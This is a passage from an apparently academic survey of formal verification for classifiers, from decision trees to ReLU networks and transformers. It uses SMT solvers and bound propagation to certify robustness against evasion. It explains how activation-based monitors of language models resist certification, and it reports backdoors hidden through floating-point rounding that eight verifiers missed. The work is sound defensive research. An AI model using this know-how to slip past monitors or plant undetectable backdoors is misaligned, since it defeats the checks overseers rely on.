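Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese report in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* that VeriGB, the SMT-based program in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, needed optimisations of its own to be practical. One way to reduce the work is to remove leaves that the attacker can't reach. If malware can change a pulse of 150 by at most 8 beats, a test for a pulse above 120 is always true, so every leaf on the false branch can be removed. A query about small changes to one input may therefore be manageable even if the classifier is too large to check over all inputs.

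Kantchelian and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to find the smallest change to each of 100 images of the digits 2 and 6 that would evade a classifier. They solved the problem for 1,000 boosted trees of depth four and for a random forest of 80 trees up to 22 levels deep. Both models mislabeled at most 0.25% of the test images, but they were the easiest to evade of all the classifiers tested, by every measure of change.

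An RBF kernel SVM appeared to be the hardest to evade, but the researchers had no exact method for attacking it. They used gradient and coordinate searches, which may have missed smaller changes that would also evade it.

The researchers also retrained the boosted trees on altered images. Over 1,000 rounds, they used a fast approximate search to create more than 11 million of these images, each with at most 28 of its 784 pixels changed. The new classifier had 1,000 trees of depth six, and the mixed-integer solver was still running after a day on a six-core computer, so they used the best attack it had found after an hour. Evading the new classifier this way required changing more pixels than before, but a longer search might have found an attack that changed fewer. Under the other three measures, which depend on how much the pixel values change, the new classifier was easier to evade than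 the original.

A more recent experiment with alarms gave much better results for the defender. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost classifier with 300 trees of depth eight to detect network attacks. Each input summarises one connection in 82 features. The attacker can change 42 of them, such as the sizes and timing of the packets it sends. The smaller of two limits on these changes lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and the larger lets it multiply one by about five.

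| Classifier | Limit | Attacks certain to be detected | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | smaller | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| XGBoost | smaller | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random forest | larger | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| XGBoost | larger | 99.3% | 99.7% |

The gap between the last two columns comes from undecided cases. In roughly 20,000 searches over five training runs, the solver found 55 evasions that worked on the real classifier. It left 49 cases undecided, either because it ran out of time or because the attack it proposed didn't turn the alarm off. Exact search is therefore practical for some ensembles of a few hundred trees, at least when each query concerns one connection.

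Zaro also ran a simpler search that changes one feature at a time, trying values just above and below the trees' thresholds. Under the smaller limit, XGBoost missed 0.3% of the connections altered this way, even though the exact search certified 100.0%. An exact search can't miss an attack that a simpler one finds within the same limits, so the two probably differed in their starting connections or in how they enforced the limits. For example, the simpler search reorders each minimum, mean and maximum after changing them, which could move a value outside its permitted range.

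The trees in these two studies differed greatly in how easy they were to evade, and the attacker's access may be the main reason. The attacker could change every pixel of the digits, but couldn't change the server's replies or the protocol flags in the network data. Zaro suggests that many of the trees' tests use those features, but hasn't checked. The certificates cover only altered versions of known attacks. When Zaro left each family of attacks out of the training data in turn, the random forest detected an average of 76.2% of the missing family, and XGBoost only 40.2%.

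### Approximate analysis of trees

Even a single tree can be hard to analyze if the limits on the attacker are complicated. TreeCert, by Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, handles attackers described by rewriting rules and a budget, as in *TREANT*. It turns the tree and the attacker into a program and applies abstract interpretation to the result.

In TreeCert's example, the input is x = 6, y = 8, and the attacker's budget is 10. One rule lowers x by up to 1 for a cost of 5, and the other raises y by up to 1 for a cost of 4. The tree first tests whether y ≤ 10. Raising y above 10 would take three uses of the second rule and cost 12, so the attacker can't change the result of this test. The tree then tests whether x ≤ 5. One use of the first rule makes this true and changes the label. TreeCert determines this by counting how often the attacker uses each rule, without listing every possible order.

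The analysis is sound but can report attacks that don't exist. On data sets about incomes, house prices and wine, its estimate of the error rate under attack was at most 0.02 above the true value. It finished in under an hour in every test, while listing representative attacks took more than 12 hours on the income data with a budget of 100.

Calzavara and colleagues tested only single trees. They expect that extending the analysis to ensembles will be straightforward to program, but leave its precision and speed to later work. Precision is the harder problem, because an analysis that handles each tree separately and adds up the lowest reachable leaves would give a lower bound of −2 for the pair of trees that always total 1. With hundreds of trees, such errors could add up until the bound is too loose to prove anything.

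## Neural networks and language models

Falaschi and colleagues include neural networks in their proposal but give no exact formulas for them. A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. Falaschi and colleagues point to two methods by other researchers for turning a network into logic. One approximates the inputs and output of each unit by Boolean values. The other trains a second network together with the classifier to produce formulas that explain the classifier's labels.

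Neither method gives formulas that agree with the classifier on every input. A unit might output 0.01 for one patient and 3 for another, and a Boolean value could record both as "on". If a solver found such formulas unsatisfiable, the proof would apply only to the approximation, so an attack on the real classifier might still exist.

### An exact formula for each unit

The most common function in a unit is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. With z for the weighted sum and h for the output, the exact formula is

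(z > 0 AND h = z) OR (z ≤ 0 AND h = 0).

Both cases are linear, so an analyst can write a whole ReLU network in linear real arithmetic. The difficulty comes from the *or*. Suppose an attacker can set a feature x to anything from 0 to 4, and a network with two units turns the alarm on when its score is positive:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x − 2)

score = 2.5 − 2h₁ + 3h₂

Each unit has two cases, which makes four combinations.

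| First unit | Second unit | Values of x | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | 0 to 1 | 2.5 |
| positive | zero | above 1, up to 2 | 4.5 − 2x, at least 0.5 |
| positive | positive | above 2, up to 4 | x − 1.5, above 0.5 |
| zero | positive | none | |

The last combination is impossible because x can't be both at most 1 and above 2. In the other three, the score stays positive, so the attacker can't silence the alarm.

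A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is more than a billion for 30 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Limits on what the attacker can change often rule out many of them. If x can vary only between 2.5 and 3.5, both units are always positive and one combination remains. The difficulty of a query therefore depends more on how many units can still be in either case than on the total number of units.

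### The first solvers for networks

Even the small network for handwritten digits that Huang and colleagues describe had over 60,000 parameters (weights and constants) and 21,632 units in its first layer. To keep the work manageable, their program, DLV, searches the network one layer at a time. At each step it maps the region of similar images and the permitted alterations to the next layer's outputs and continues there. Deeper layers are thought to separate the classes further, until a flat boundary can tell them apart.

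Huang and colleagues concede that exploring a whole region in the smallest possible steps is impractical. Even if each of 784 pixels can only stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are about 10³⁷⁴ possible images. The method also assumes that a person would give the same label to everything in the region at each layer. People can judge this by comparing pictures, but not by comparing lists of a network's internal values.

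In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks that extends the simplex method described earlier. The solver treats each unit's weighted sum z and output h as separate variables and at first allows values that violate h = max(0, z). It then repairs these violations one at a time, much as simplex repairs a violated bound. It splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to repair that unit repeatedly, so it can often reach an answer without splitting most of the network.

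Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only about 13,000 parameters, with 300 units in six layers, five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

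Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. As with rule sets, the reason is that a network can represent any SAT problem. Take the clause "A OR B OR NOT C" and give each letter an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

max(0, c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. With one such unit for each clause, the outputs add up to 0 exactly when all the clauses hold.

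The query must exclude inputs between 0 and 1, since setting all three letters to 0.5 would also give 0. The quantity a − max(0, 2a − 1) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If the query also requires the sum of this quantity over all three letters to be 0, only true SAT solutions remain.

Edoardo Manino built 100 test networks on this principle for the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, using SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Half of the problems have a solution. Four of the 13 competing programs settled all 100. Two others, NNV and n2v, found all 50 solutions but couldn't prove that any of the other 50 problems had none. A program that is good at finding attacks may therefore be unable to prove that none exist.

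### Bounds and branching

Earlier programs began by splitting units into exact cases. The fastest programs today first compute bounds on the score, as SAVer does for kernel machines, and split units only where the bounds are too loose.

In the two-unit network, h₁ lies between 0 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 2 for inputs from 0 to 4. If we treat h₁ and h₂ as independent, the lowest score is 2.5 − 2 × 3 + 3 × 0 = −3.5, which doesn't settle whether any input in that range evades the alarm.

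Linear bounds keep track of how both units depend on x. The output h₁ never rises above the straight line between its values at the two ends of the range, so h₁ ≤ 0.75x. From below, a ReLU's output is always at least a times its weighted sum, for any a between 0 and 1. For the second unit, this means h₂ ≥ a(x − 2). With a = 0 or a = 1 the lowest score is still −3.5, but a = 0.5 gives

score ≥ 2.5 − 1.5x + 1.5(x − 2) = −0.5.

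Here x cancels. This bound is much better, but it still doesn't exclude an attack.

The program now branches on the second unit. If x is at most 2, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 0.5x, so the score is at least 2.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. If x is above 2, both units are positive and the score is exactly x − 1.5, which is above 0.5. Both branches are safe, and the program never had to split the first unit. In a large network, one such bound can save the program from checking an enormous number of combinations.

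The program α,β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues rank first, works this way. It adjusts the slopes (the a in the example) by gradient ascent to raise the bound, and it includes the conditions from each branch in the next calculation. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can bound many branches at once, whereas a general SMT solver runs simplex on one combination after another. The score is linear within any branch that fixes every unit to one case, so with enough time the method can answer any query about a ReLU network.

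According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), bounds of this kind can be very loose but work well in practice. The competition included a deliberately simple program that runs a gradient search and then computes bounds without branching. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, while α,β-CROWN proved all 139. Branching therefore matters even for these small networks.

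The best place to branch depends on the network. PyRAT, which came third, splits input ranges when a network is small and units when it is large. Halving input ranges works well for five aircraft measurements but not for thousands of pixels.

Ideas from SMT solving are still in use. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, follows the DPLL(T) scheme and learns clauses from conflicts, but it checks each combination with approximate bounds before trying any method that needs more computation.

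### What the 2026 competition settled

Eight teams took part in the competition in 2025, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 sets of queries in the main track. A year later there were 11 teams and 24 sets. A program earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, which discouraged guessing. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%.

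| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 100% |
| Images, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Images, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Images, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Images, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

Many ACAS Xu proofs that took Reluplex far longer now take about two seconds. Faster hardware explains part of the speedup, since the 2026 programs could use a modern graphics processor.

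The percentages don't measure how difficulty grows with size, because people chose which queries to include. The VGGNet16 set has only 18 queries, and some let the attacker change only one pixel. For the transformers and the images with 100 classes, each set's organizers removed the queries that simple bounds could already prove. One set uses Relusplitter, a program that makes queries harder by rewriting a network so that more of its units can be either active or inactive, without changing the network's outputs. NeuralSAT settled only 90% of this set, and PyRAT 78%.

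Almost all these queries concern small changes to one input, but checking a property such as monotonicity requires two copies of the network. The competition's original query language, a subset of SMT-LIB, couldn't express this directly. A version released in 2026 can, and it also allows constraints that link several inputs.

As with SMT solvers, users have to trust a verifier that gives no proof. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, took second place in the 2026 competition and settled 3,108 queries in the main track without a penalty. The rules didn't require checkable proofs of "unsatisfiable" answers, though Ladner and colleagues hope to require them eventually.

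### Attention

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Most language models are transformers, a type of network whose layers combine tokens through a calculation called attention.

For each token, fixed weights produce three lists: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the network multiplies its query by the key of each token, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives scores s₁ to sₙ for the n tokens. With v₁ to vₙ for their values, the result is

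(e^s₁ × v₁ + … + e^sₙ × vₙ) / (e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ).

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give the first value a weight of about 73% and the second about 27%.

In a ReLU network, every multiplication involves a fixed weight, so the formula stays linear. In a transformer's attention layers, the queries, keys, values and attention weights all depend on the text, so the formula multiplies unknowns by each other. It also contains exponentials, which the analyst can't drop as in logistic regression, because the next layer uses the exact attention weights and not just their order. As with an RBF kernel, no known procedure can decide every such formula over the real numbers.

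A program can still compute bounds, but they are looser because bounding queries and keys separately ignores how the two vary together. The resulting errors carry into the next layer, which adds more.

The transformers in the competition have two or three layers and three attention heads (separate attention calculations in the same layer), and recognize about 60% of ordinary test images. The organizers of this set deliberately made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The attacker could change each color value by at most 1/255, the smallest step in a normal digital image. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties.

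Another program, ACT, reported all 200 as proved. That result may be right, but the set is a weak test for faulty verifiers because its organizers had removed nearly every query with a known attack. A program that answered "safe" every time would also have scored 100%. Elsewhere in the main track, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

A different set contains image generators, some of them transformers, with 500,000 to 68 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the set's 21 queries, but those queries vary only five inputs, each within a small range. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as the largest network in the dedicated transformer set.

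### What complexity theory implies for transformers

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the simplest query, which is whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. They consider encoders, which process a text once and give one result, as an alarm does. If "accept" means that the alarm stays off, this is the search for an evading text with no other conditions on the text. The answer depends on what limits apply.

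| Texts and numbers allowed | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Any length, unlimited precision | undecidable |
| Length at most n, with the query's size growing in step with n | NP-complete |
| Length at most n, with n written as a binary number | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Any length, numbers with a fixed count of bits | decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |

"Undecidable" means that no program can answer every such query, however long it runs. NEXPTIME contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, and no algorithm can solve the hardest of them in polynomial time. The second and third rows differ because a limit of a million tokens takes only 20 binary digits to write, so a short query can be about very long texts.

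Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, prove that the same question is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with fixed precision, which means that the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the transformer in the worst case. They trace this to how much a small transformer can express, since an equivalent recurrent network (an older design that processes text one token at a time) may have to be exponentially larger. The two papers' bounds needn't match because, as Sälzer and colleagues note, there is no standard definition of a transformer encoder.

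These results show that no single program can answer every query about texts of any length. They matter less for a real alarm, which limits the length of its input. With a modest limit, the problem is NP-complete, like the queries about rule sets, tree ensembles and ReLU networks that solvers often handle. The theory therefore doesn't explain why transformers are so much harder in practice. Their size, their nonlinear arithmetic and the number of possible texts matter more.

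### Texts as inputs

An attacker can shift a sensor reading by a small amount, such as a tenth of a beat, but can only change text in whole tokens. Suppose the attacker can replace three tokens in a 100-token text, choosing from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 161,700 ways to choose the positions and about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ ways to fill them, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ texts in total. Checking them all at a million texts per second would take about 640,000 years.

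A single replacement produces only about five million possible texts. An analyst could run the classifier on them all and get a complete answer without a solver. Each further replacement multiplies the number of texts by more than a million, so testing them all becomes impractical after very few replacements.

A solver could represent each position with 50,000 binary variables, exactly one of which must be 1. For 100 tokens, that takes five million variables, not counting those for the network's layers. The alternative is to draw a box around the lists of numbers that represent the permitted tokens and compute bounds for the whole box. This is sound, but most points in the box represent no token, so a reported attack may not correspond to any text.

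The limits on the attacker are also harder to write. A malicious request has to remain malicious after the change, so the query needs a formula for "has the same meaning", and no agreed formula exists. A limit on the number of changed words allows the attacker to add "not", which can reverse a sentence, but excludes a paraphrase that replaces nearly every word and keeps the meaning. A list of approved synonyms is precise, but an attacker does not have to keep to it.

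Huang and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem with images, because "looks the same to a person" can't be written as a formula either. They could avoid it by allowing only changes so small that no one would dispute that the image looked the same, but text has no equivalent of a barely visible change.

Some properties of texts don't depend on meaning. Sälzer and colleagues give the example of checking that a transformer accepts only texts in which every key from a given list comes directly before a permitted value. Another example is finding the smallest set of spam keywords that always leads to rejection. Both problems can be stated exactly, but they cover only a small part of what an alarm on harmful text is meant to detect.

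### Verifying only the last step

One option is to leave the language model out of the query. The safeNLP queries, which Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues prepared for the competition, do this for two chatbot alarms. One should recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions where bad advice could do harm.

Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the queries use 30 numbers for each sentence. A small ReLU network with 128 hidden units then classifies the list. For each sentence that should trigger the alarm, the researchers generated variants with altered characters, altered words or a new phrasing. They then drew the smallest box containing the variants' lists of numbers. The query was whether the network keeps the alarm on everywhere in the box.

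α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries with a limit of 20 seconds each. It proved 418 boxes safe and found a counterexample in the other 662. But each counterexample is a point among 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that Sentence-BERT would turn into that point. In the other direction, a new paraphrase may fall outside a box that the program proved safe. The results describe the small network accurately without establishing which sentences can evade the alarm.

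The same gap affects an alarm that looks simpler, a linear classifier that monitors a language model using the activations (the outputs of the units) in one of its layers as features. On its own, this is the easiest classifier to analyze. If an attacker could shift each activation by up to a known amount, the formula for the largest drop in a weighted sum would be enough to answer the query.

The attacker can't set activations directly, however. The attacker writes a text, and the language model computes the activations from it. The exact query is

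permitted text AND every layer up to the monitored one AND weighted sum ≤ threshold.

All of this query comes from the language model except for one inequality, which comes from the classifier. If the attacker also needs the language model to produce a particular answer, the query must include the layers after the monitored one.

Leaving those layers out can make the solver report an attack that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Suppose the alarm is on when a₁ − a₂ > 1, and a text produces the activations a₁ = 5 and a₂ = 2. If the solver can change each activation independently by up to 1.5, it can reduce the difference to 0 and turn the alarm off. But if every permitted change of wording moves both activations by the same amount, the difference is always 3 and no attack exists. If the solver can change each activation by at most 0.5, the difference stays at 2 or more and it finds no attack.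 This rules out an attack by a permitted text only if someone has shown that no such text moves either activation by more than 0.5.

An analyst could rely on the simple calculation if they had such a limit for every permitted text. But finding the limit requires computing bounds through all the earlier layers, and for a large transformer those bounds are likely to be far too loose.

### Whether guarantees can reach large systems

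Sälzer and colleagues conclude that sound and complete automatic verification of transformers with fixed-width numbers is practically intractable, and Bergsträßer and colleagues call basic verification problems for transformers "provably intractable". These proofs rule out a practical guarantee if a guarantee means a program that answers every query about every transformer.

A useful guarantee can be much narrower. Sälzer and colleagues note that their undecidability result doesn't exclude incomplete methods, which may return "don't know", and that all existing verifiers for transformers are of this type. Worst-case results have also been a poor guide to progress on ReLU networks. Verifying them was already known to be NP-complete in 2017, but verifiers have since gone from handling networks with 13,000 parameters to answering a few queries about one with 138 million. NeuralSAT's developers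 have begun work on bounds for large GPT-style networks, under the name ZonoGPT.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen tested six image networks trained this way, all far smaller than language models, on 10,000 images each with up to 1,000 seconds per query. One network labeled 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the labels for 66.0% were both correct and robust to changes of up to 2/255 in each color value. When Kaulen trained the same type of network for changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries ran out of time. Kaulen argues that better training has limited practical value if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computing.

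safeNLP proposes a more modest role for verification, in which a small verified network screens the inputs to a larger system. This makes the proof feasible, but the proof covers only the filter, and only for inputs inside the boxes chosen for verification. Whether the filter protects the larger system depends on the unverified step that turns text into numbers.

On this evidence, solvers may well become able to check larger networks for properties that someone can write down, such as those involving small changes to an image or rules about the order of tokens. Faster solvers and hardware would help, but they would not provide a formula for "this text still asks for the same harmful thing". Without that formula, a solver cannot be given an exact query about the most important attack on a language alarm, which is rewording a harmful request to evade it.

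## Does "unsatisfiable" mean secure?

Falaschi and colleagues infer from an "unsatisfiable" result that the system is secure. The inference needs five premises:

1. The formulas match the program that runs on the device.
2. The limits cover every attacker the device will face.
3. The cases checked represent the cases to come.
4. The solver's answer is correct.
5. The alarm is right when nobody tampers with the input.

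The solver's answer doesn't establish any of these, so each needs its own evidence.

### The formulas and the program

Solvers calculate with exact fractions, while most programs round. A single-precision number holds 24 binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can represent only every second whole number. Suppose an alarm for stolen data goes on when a computer sends more bytes than it receives. With w for bytes sent over the web, m for bytes sent by email and r for bytes received, the alarm is on when

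w + m − r > 0.

If w = 16,777,216, m = 1 and r = 16,777,216, the exact score w + m − r is 1, so a query that requires the alarm to be off at these values is unsatisfiable. But if a single-precision program adds w and m first, it rounds their sum to 16,777,216, subtracts r and gets 0, so its alarm stays off. If it subtracts r from w before adding m, it gets 1 and the alarm goes on. Double precision gives 1 in either order.

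Such small errors matter only near the boundary, but that is where attackers look. For a linear classifier with score w·x + b, the distance from an input to the boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In exact arithmetic, no change smaller than this distance can alter the label. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, tested this on 45 linear SVMs, each trained to tell two handwritten digits apart. They computed the distance with ordinary rounding, moved each test image that far towards the boundary, and tried 5,000 almost identical versions of the result. For 44 of the 45 SVMs, they found changes that altered the label although their computed size was within the supposedly safe distance. The attack worked on up to 23.24% of an SVM's test images.

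Much of this success came from rounding in the measured size of the change. When Jin and colleagues counted only changes whose true size was certainly within the computed distance, the attack worked on 11 SVMs and at most 0.16% of the images. An exact solver would remove the error from the computed distance, but the program would still round when calculating the score.

Subtracting a small fixed amount from the distance is not a reliable fix, because the rounding error grows with the number of features and the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose error reaches about 1,000. The analyst therefore has to calculate the margin for each case. For a weighted sum in single precision, the total error is at most roughly 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the number of terms times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. In the example, this bound is about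 6 bytes. If the analyst changes the attacker's goal from w + m − r ≤ 0 to w + m − r ≤ 6, the query becomes satisfiable, so evasion through rounding error can't be ruled out. When a query with this margin included is unsatisfiable, the proof also covers the rounded calculation.

Jin and colleagues automate a similar correction with interval arithmetic that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. On randomly generated linear classifiers, this reduced their attack's success rate from as much as 50% to zero.

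Neural networks add many terms, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to hide backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits. They added units that compute sums like w + m − r, whose result depends on the precision or the order of addition. An unexpected result switches the network to wrong labels. One backdoored network labeled 98.11% of the test images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it handled one at a time.

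Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, and all eight missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the best hidden of the three that depended on order. That best-hidden backdoor did not switch on in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried. Since the researchers designed these networks to deceive, the results don't show how often an ordinary network has such a fault, but they are a serious warning to anyone who verifies a classifier from an untrusted supplier.

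If the device always uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition, a verifier that computes bounds in exactly the same way gives valid bounds for the deployed network. Szász and colleagues prove this but don't provide such a verifier.

### The limits and the attacker

The assumption that malware can shift a blood-pressure reading by at most 20 is about the sensor's hardware and the attacker's skill, so analyzing the classifier cannot confirm it. New malware may exceed this limit even if all known malware stays within it.

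The analyst can search for the weakest attacker who succeeds instead of assuming a limit. The 40-year-old with a pulse of 150 has a score 10 above the heart monitor's threshold. An attacker who controls only the pulse has to lower it by 10 beats, and one who controls only the age has to lower it by 20 years. If the attacker controls both, the distance formula gives a smallest change of 10/√1.25, or about 8.9, which means lowering the pulse by 8 beats and the age by 4 years. The manufacturer can compare these figures with what the hardware allows.

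The distance of 8.9 combines beats and years as if they were equally hard to change, so the separate figures for each sensor are more useful. The change needed to silence an alarm also differs between patients. The original blood-pressure alarm goes on above 130, so malware can silence it by lowering a true reading of 135 by 5, but must lower a true reading of 170 by 40. If a doctor is mainly worried about readings above 170, the relevant figure is 40.

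This search finds only attacks that the query can express. Malware might mute the monitor's speaker, drain its battery or block its message to the hospital. The classifier would still turn the alarm on, but nobody would receive the warning. Protecting against these attacks requires analyzing the whole device.

### The cases checked and the cases to come

A proof for each patient in a test set doesn't cover patients outside it. Suppose malware can change the reported pulse by at most 8 beats. A 40-year-old with a pulse of 150 is safe, because the lowest pulse the malware can report is 142, which still triggers the alarm. But it can report a similar patient's pulse of 147 as 139 and keep the alarm off. The test result therefore depends on which of the two patients is in the test set.

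*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter measure. A classifier is *robust* on an input if it gives the correct label and no permitted change alters that label. It is *resilient* if it is robust on that input and no permitted change alters the label of any input in a small neighborhood around it. The neighborhood represents other cases that could have been in the sample, while the permitted changes are what an attacker can do to each of them. With a neighborhood of 3 beats in either direction, the heart monitor is robust but not resilient for the patient with a pulse of 150. At 152 it is both, because the lowest neighbor is 149, which the malware can lower only to 141.

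The researchers tested decision trees and small forests against an attacker who can alter one feature. Some of the trees were trained in the ordinary way and others with TREANT, whose rewriting rules appeared earlier. For each test record, the researchers drew 100 records from its neighborhood. They then built the worst test set they could from these, choosing a neighbor on which the classifier was not robust wherever they had found one.

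| Data and classifier | Accuracy | Robustness | Robustness on the unluckiest test set | Resilience, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor faults, one ordinary tree of depth 5 | 100% | 93.3% | 40.1% | 39.9% |
| Motor faults, nine ordinary trees | 100% | 99.2% | 94.2% | 90.5% |
| Motor faults, one TREANT tree of depth 7 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Breast cancer, one TREANT tree of depth 5 | 95.6% | 94.1% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
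| Diabetes, seven TREANT trees | 72.7% | 71.4% | 67.5% | 66.2% |

The first tree looks secure on the original test set, but most records in that set have a close neighbor on which the tree is not robust. The 40.1% figure doesn't predict robustness on a new sample, because it assumes that every record is replaced by its worst close neighbor. When Calzavara and colleagues drew whole test sets at random from the neighborhoods, the robustness of seven-tree forests varied by at most about seven percentage points.

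To calculate resilience, their program first uses the model, without test data, to find the regions where an attacker might be able to change the label. It then checks whether each record's neighborhood stays outside them. The program may mark too large a region as unsafe, so the last column is a lower bound. Analyzing nine trees took seconds, and analyzing 17 took about 16 minutes. With 11 trees, raising the attacker's budget from one altered feature to five increased the time only from about 12 seconds to 40, so an analyst can easily compare attackers of different strengths. Early experiments suggest that images with 784 pixels may be too large for the method.

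A device can also refuse to label any input inside these regions and send those cases to a doctor. This protects future patients too, though the doctor may have to review many healthy ones.

Resilience still depends on the original sample, since a new disease or a new kind of malware may produce inputs far from every neighborhood checked. The properties that Chen and colleagues prove hold for every possible input, so they don't depend on a sample. But Calzavara and colleagues object that requiring stability everywhere is often too strict, because it essentially forces the classifier to ignore every feature an attacker can alter.

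### The solver

The most serious solver bugs are soundness bugs, which make a solver return "satisfiable" when no solution exists or "unsatisfiable" when one does. Researchers look for them by running two solvers on the same altered formulas and comparing the results. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes a year of such tests on Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. The developers confirmed 819 bugs, 184 of them soundness bugs. Z3 once returned "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula containing a division by zero.

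Most of the soundness bugs involved text strings or nonlinear arithmetic. Only five involved QF_LRA, the logic used for the blood-pressure monitor, so simple linear queries are probably safer than most. However, the number may be low partly because the researchers tested some logics more than others.

More recent tests have found fewer soundness bugs, but they still find some. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) generated about ten million formulas and reported 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5, including four soundness bugs. The developers confirmed 43 of the 45. Three of the bugs in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years. In six of the 45 cases, the solver correctly answered "satisfiable" but returned values that don't satisfy the formula. An analyst can catch this kind of error by running the returned values through the classifier.

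A proof lets an analyst check an "unsatisfiable" answer independently, as *Alethe* (2021) explains, but checkers can't yet confirm every proof. *Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a tool that rechecks cvc5's proofs in Lean, a proof assistant with a small trusted core. The tool confirmed 15,271 of 21,595 proofs (71%), while the specialised checker Ethos confirmed 98%. An unconfirmed proof may still be correct, but it gives the analyst no independent reason to trust the answer.

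The proof checker can also make mistakes. *PICID* (2025) notes that Carcara uses exact arithmetic but that nobody has formally verified it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that the checker built into Marabou, a neural-network verifier, uses rounded numbers. In tests described in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Marabou's proofs passed in full for 97 of 113 queries. The proofs for the other 16 had 77 faulty branches in total, although the paper concludes that the "unsatisfiable" answers were right. Marabou also simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof, so the proof wouldn't reveal a mistake in that step.

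*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a more trustworthy checker. The researchers formally proved the correctness of its core, which applies Farkas's lemma. The checker accepted all 90 of Marabou's proofs about a network that steers a robot. Proofs about larger networks may be too big to store, because their size can grow exponentially with the number of units, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).

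Even a perfect checker confirms only that the formulas contradict each other, and the contradiction may have nothing to do with the attacker's goal. To test this, the analyst can delete that goal and run the query again. The result should be "satisfiable", because an attacker can always leave the readings unchanged. If it is still "unsatisfiable", either the patient has no alarm to silence, like the 70 kg man in the earlier example, or the remaining formulas contain a mistake. This test would catch the faulty 10% limit on negative temperatures.

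### Alarms that are wrong without an attacker

If a heart monitor's alarm never goes on, a query that requires the alarm to be on for the true readings and off for the reported ones is unsatisfiable for every patient, because the first condition always fails. An alarm that is always on also passes this test, because the second condition always fails. Calzavara and colleagues likewise observe that a classifier that always gives the same label is stable on every input.

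For this reason, their measure of robustness counts only correctly labeled inputs. The diabetes forest in the table labels 72.7% of the test patients correctly and is robust on 71.4%. An attacker can therefore add at most 1.3 percentage points to an error rate that is already 27.3%. A more accurate classifier could help many more of these patients than better protection against tampering would.

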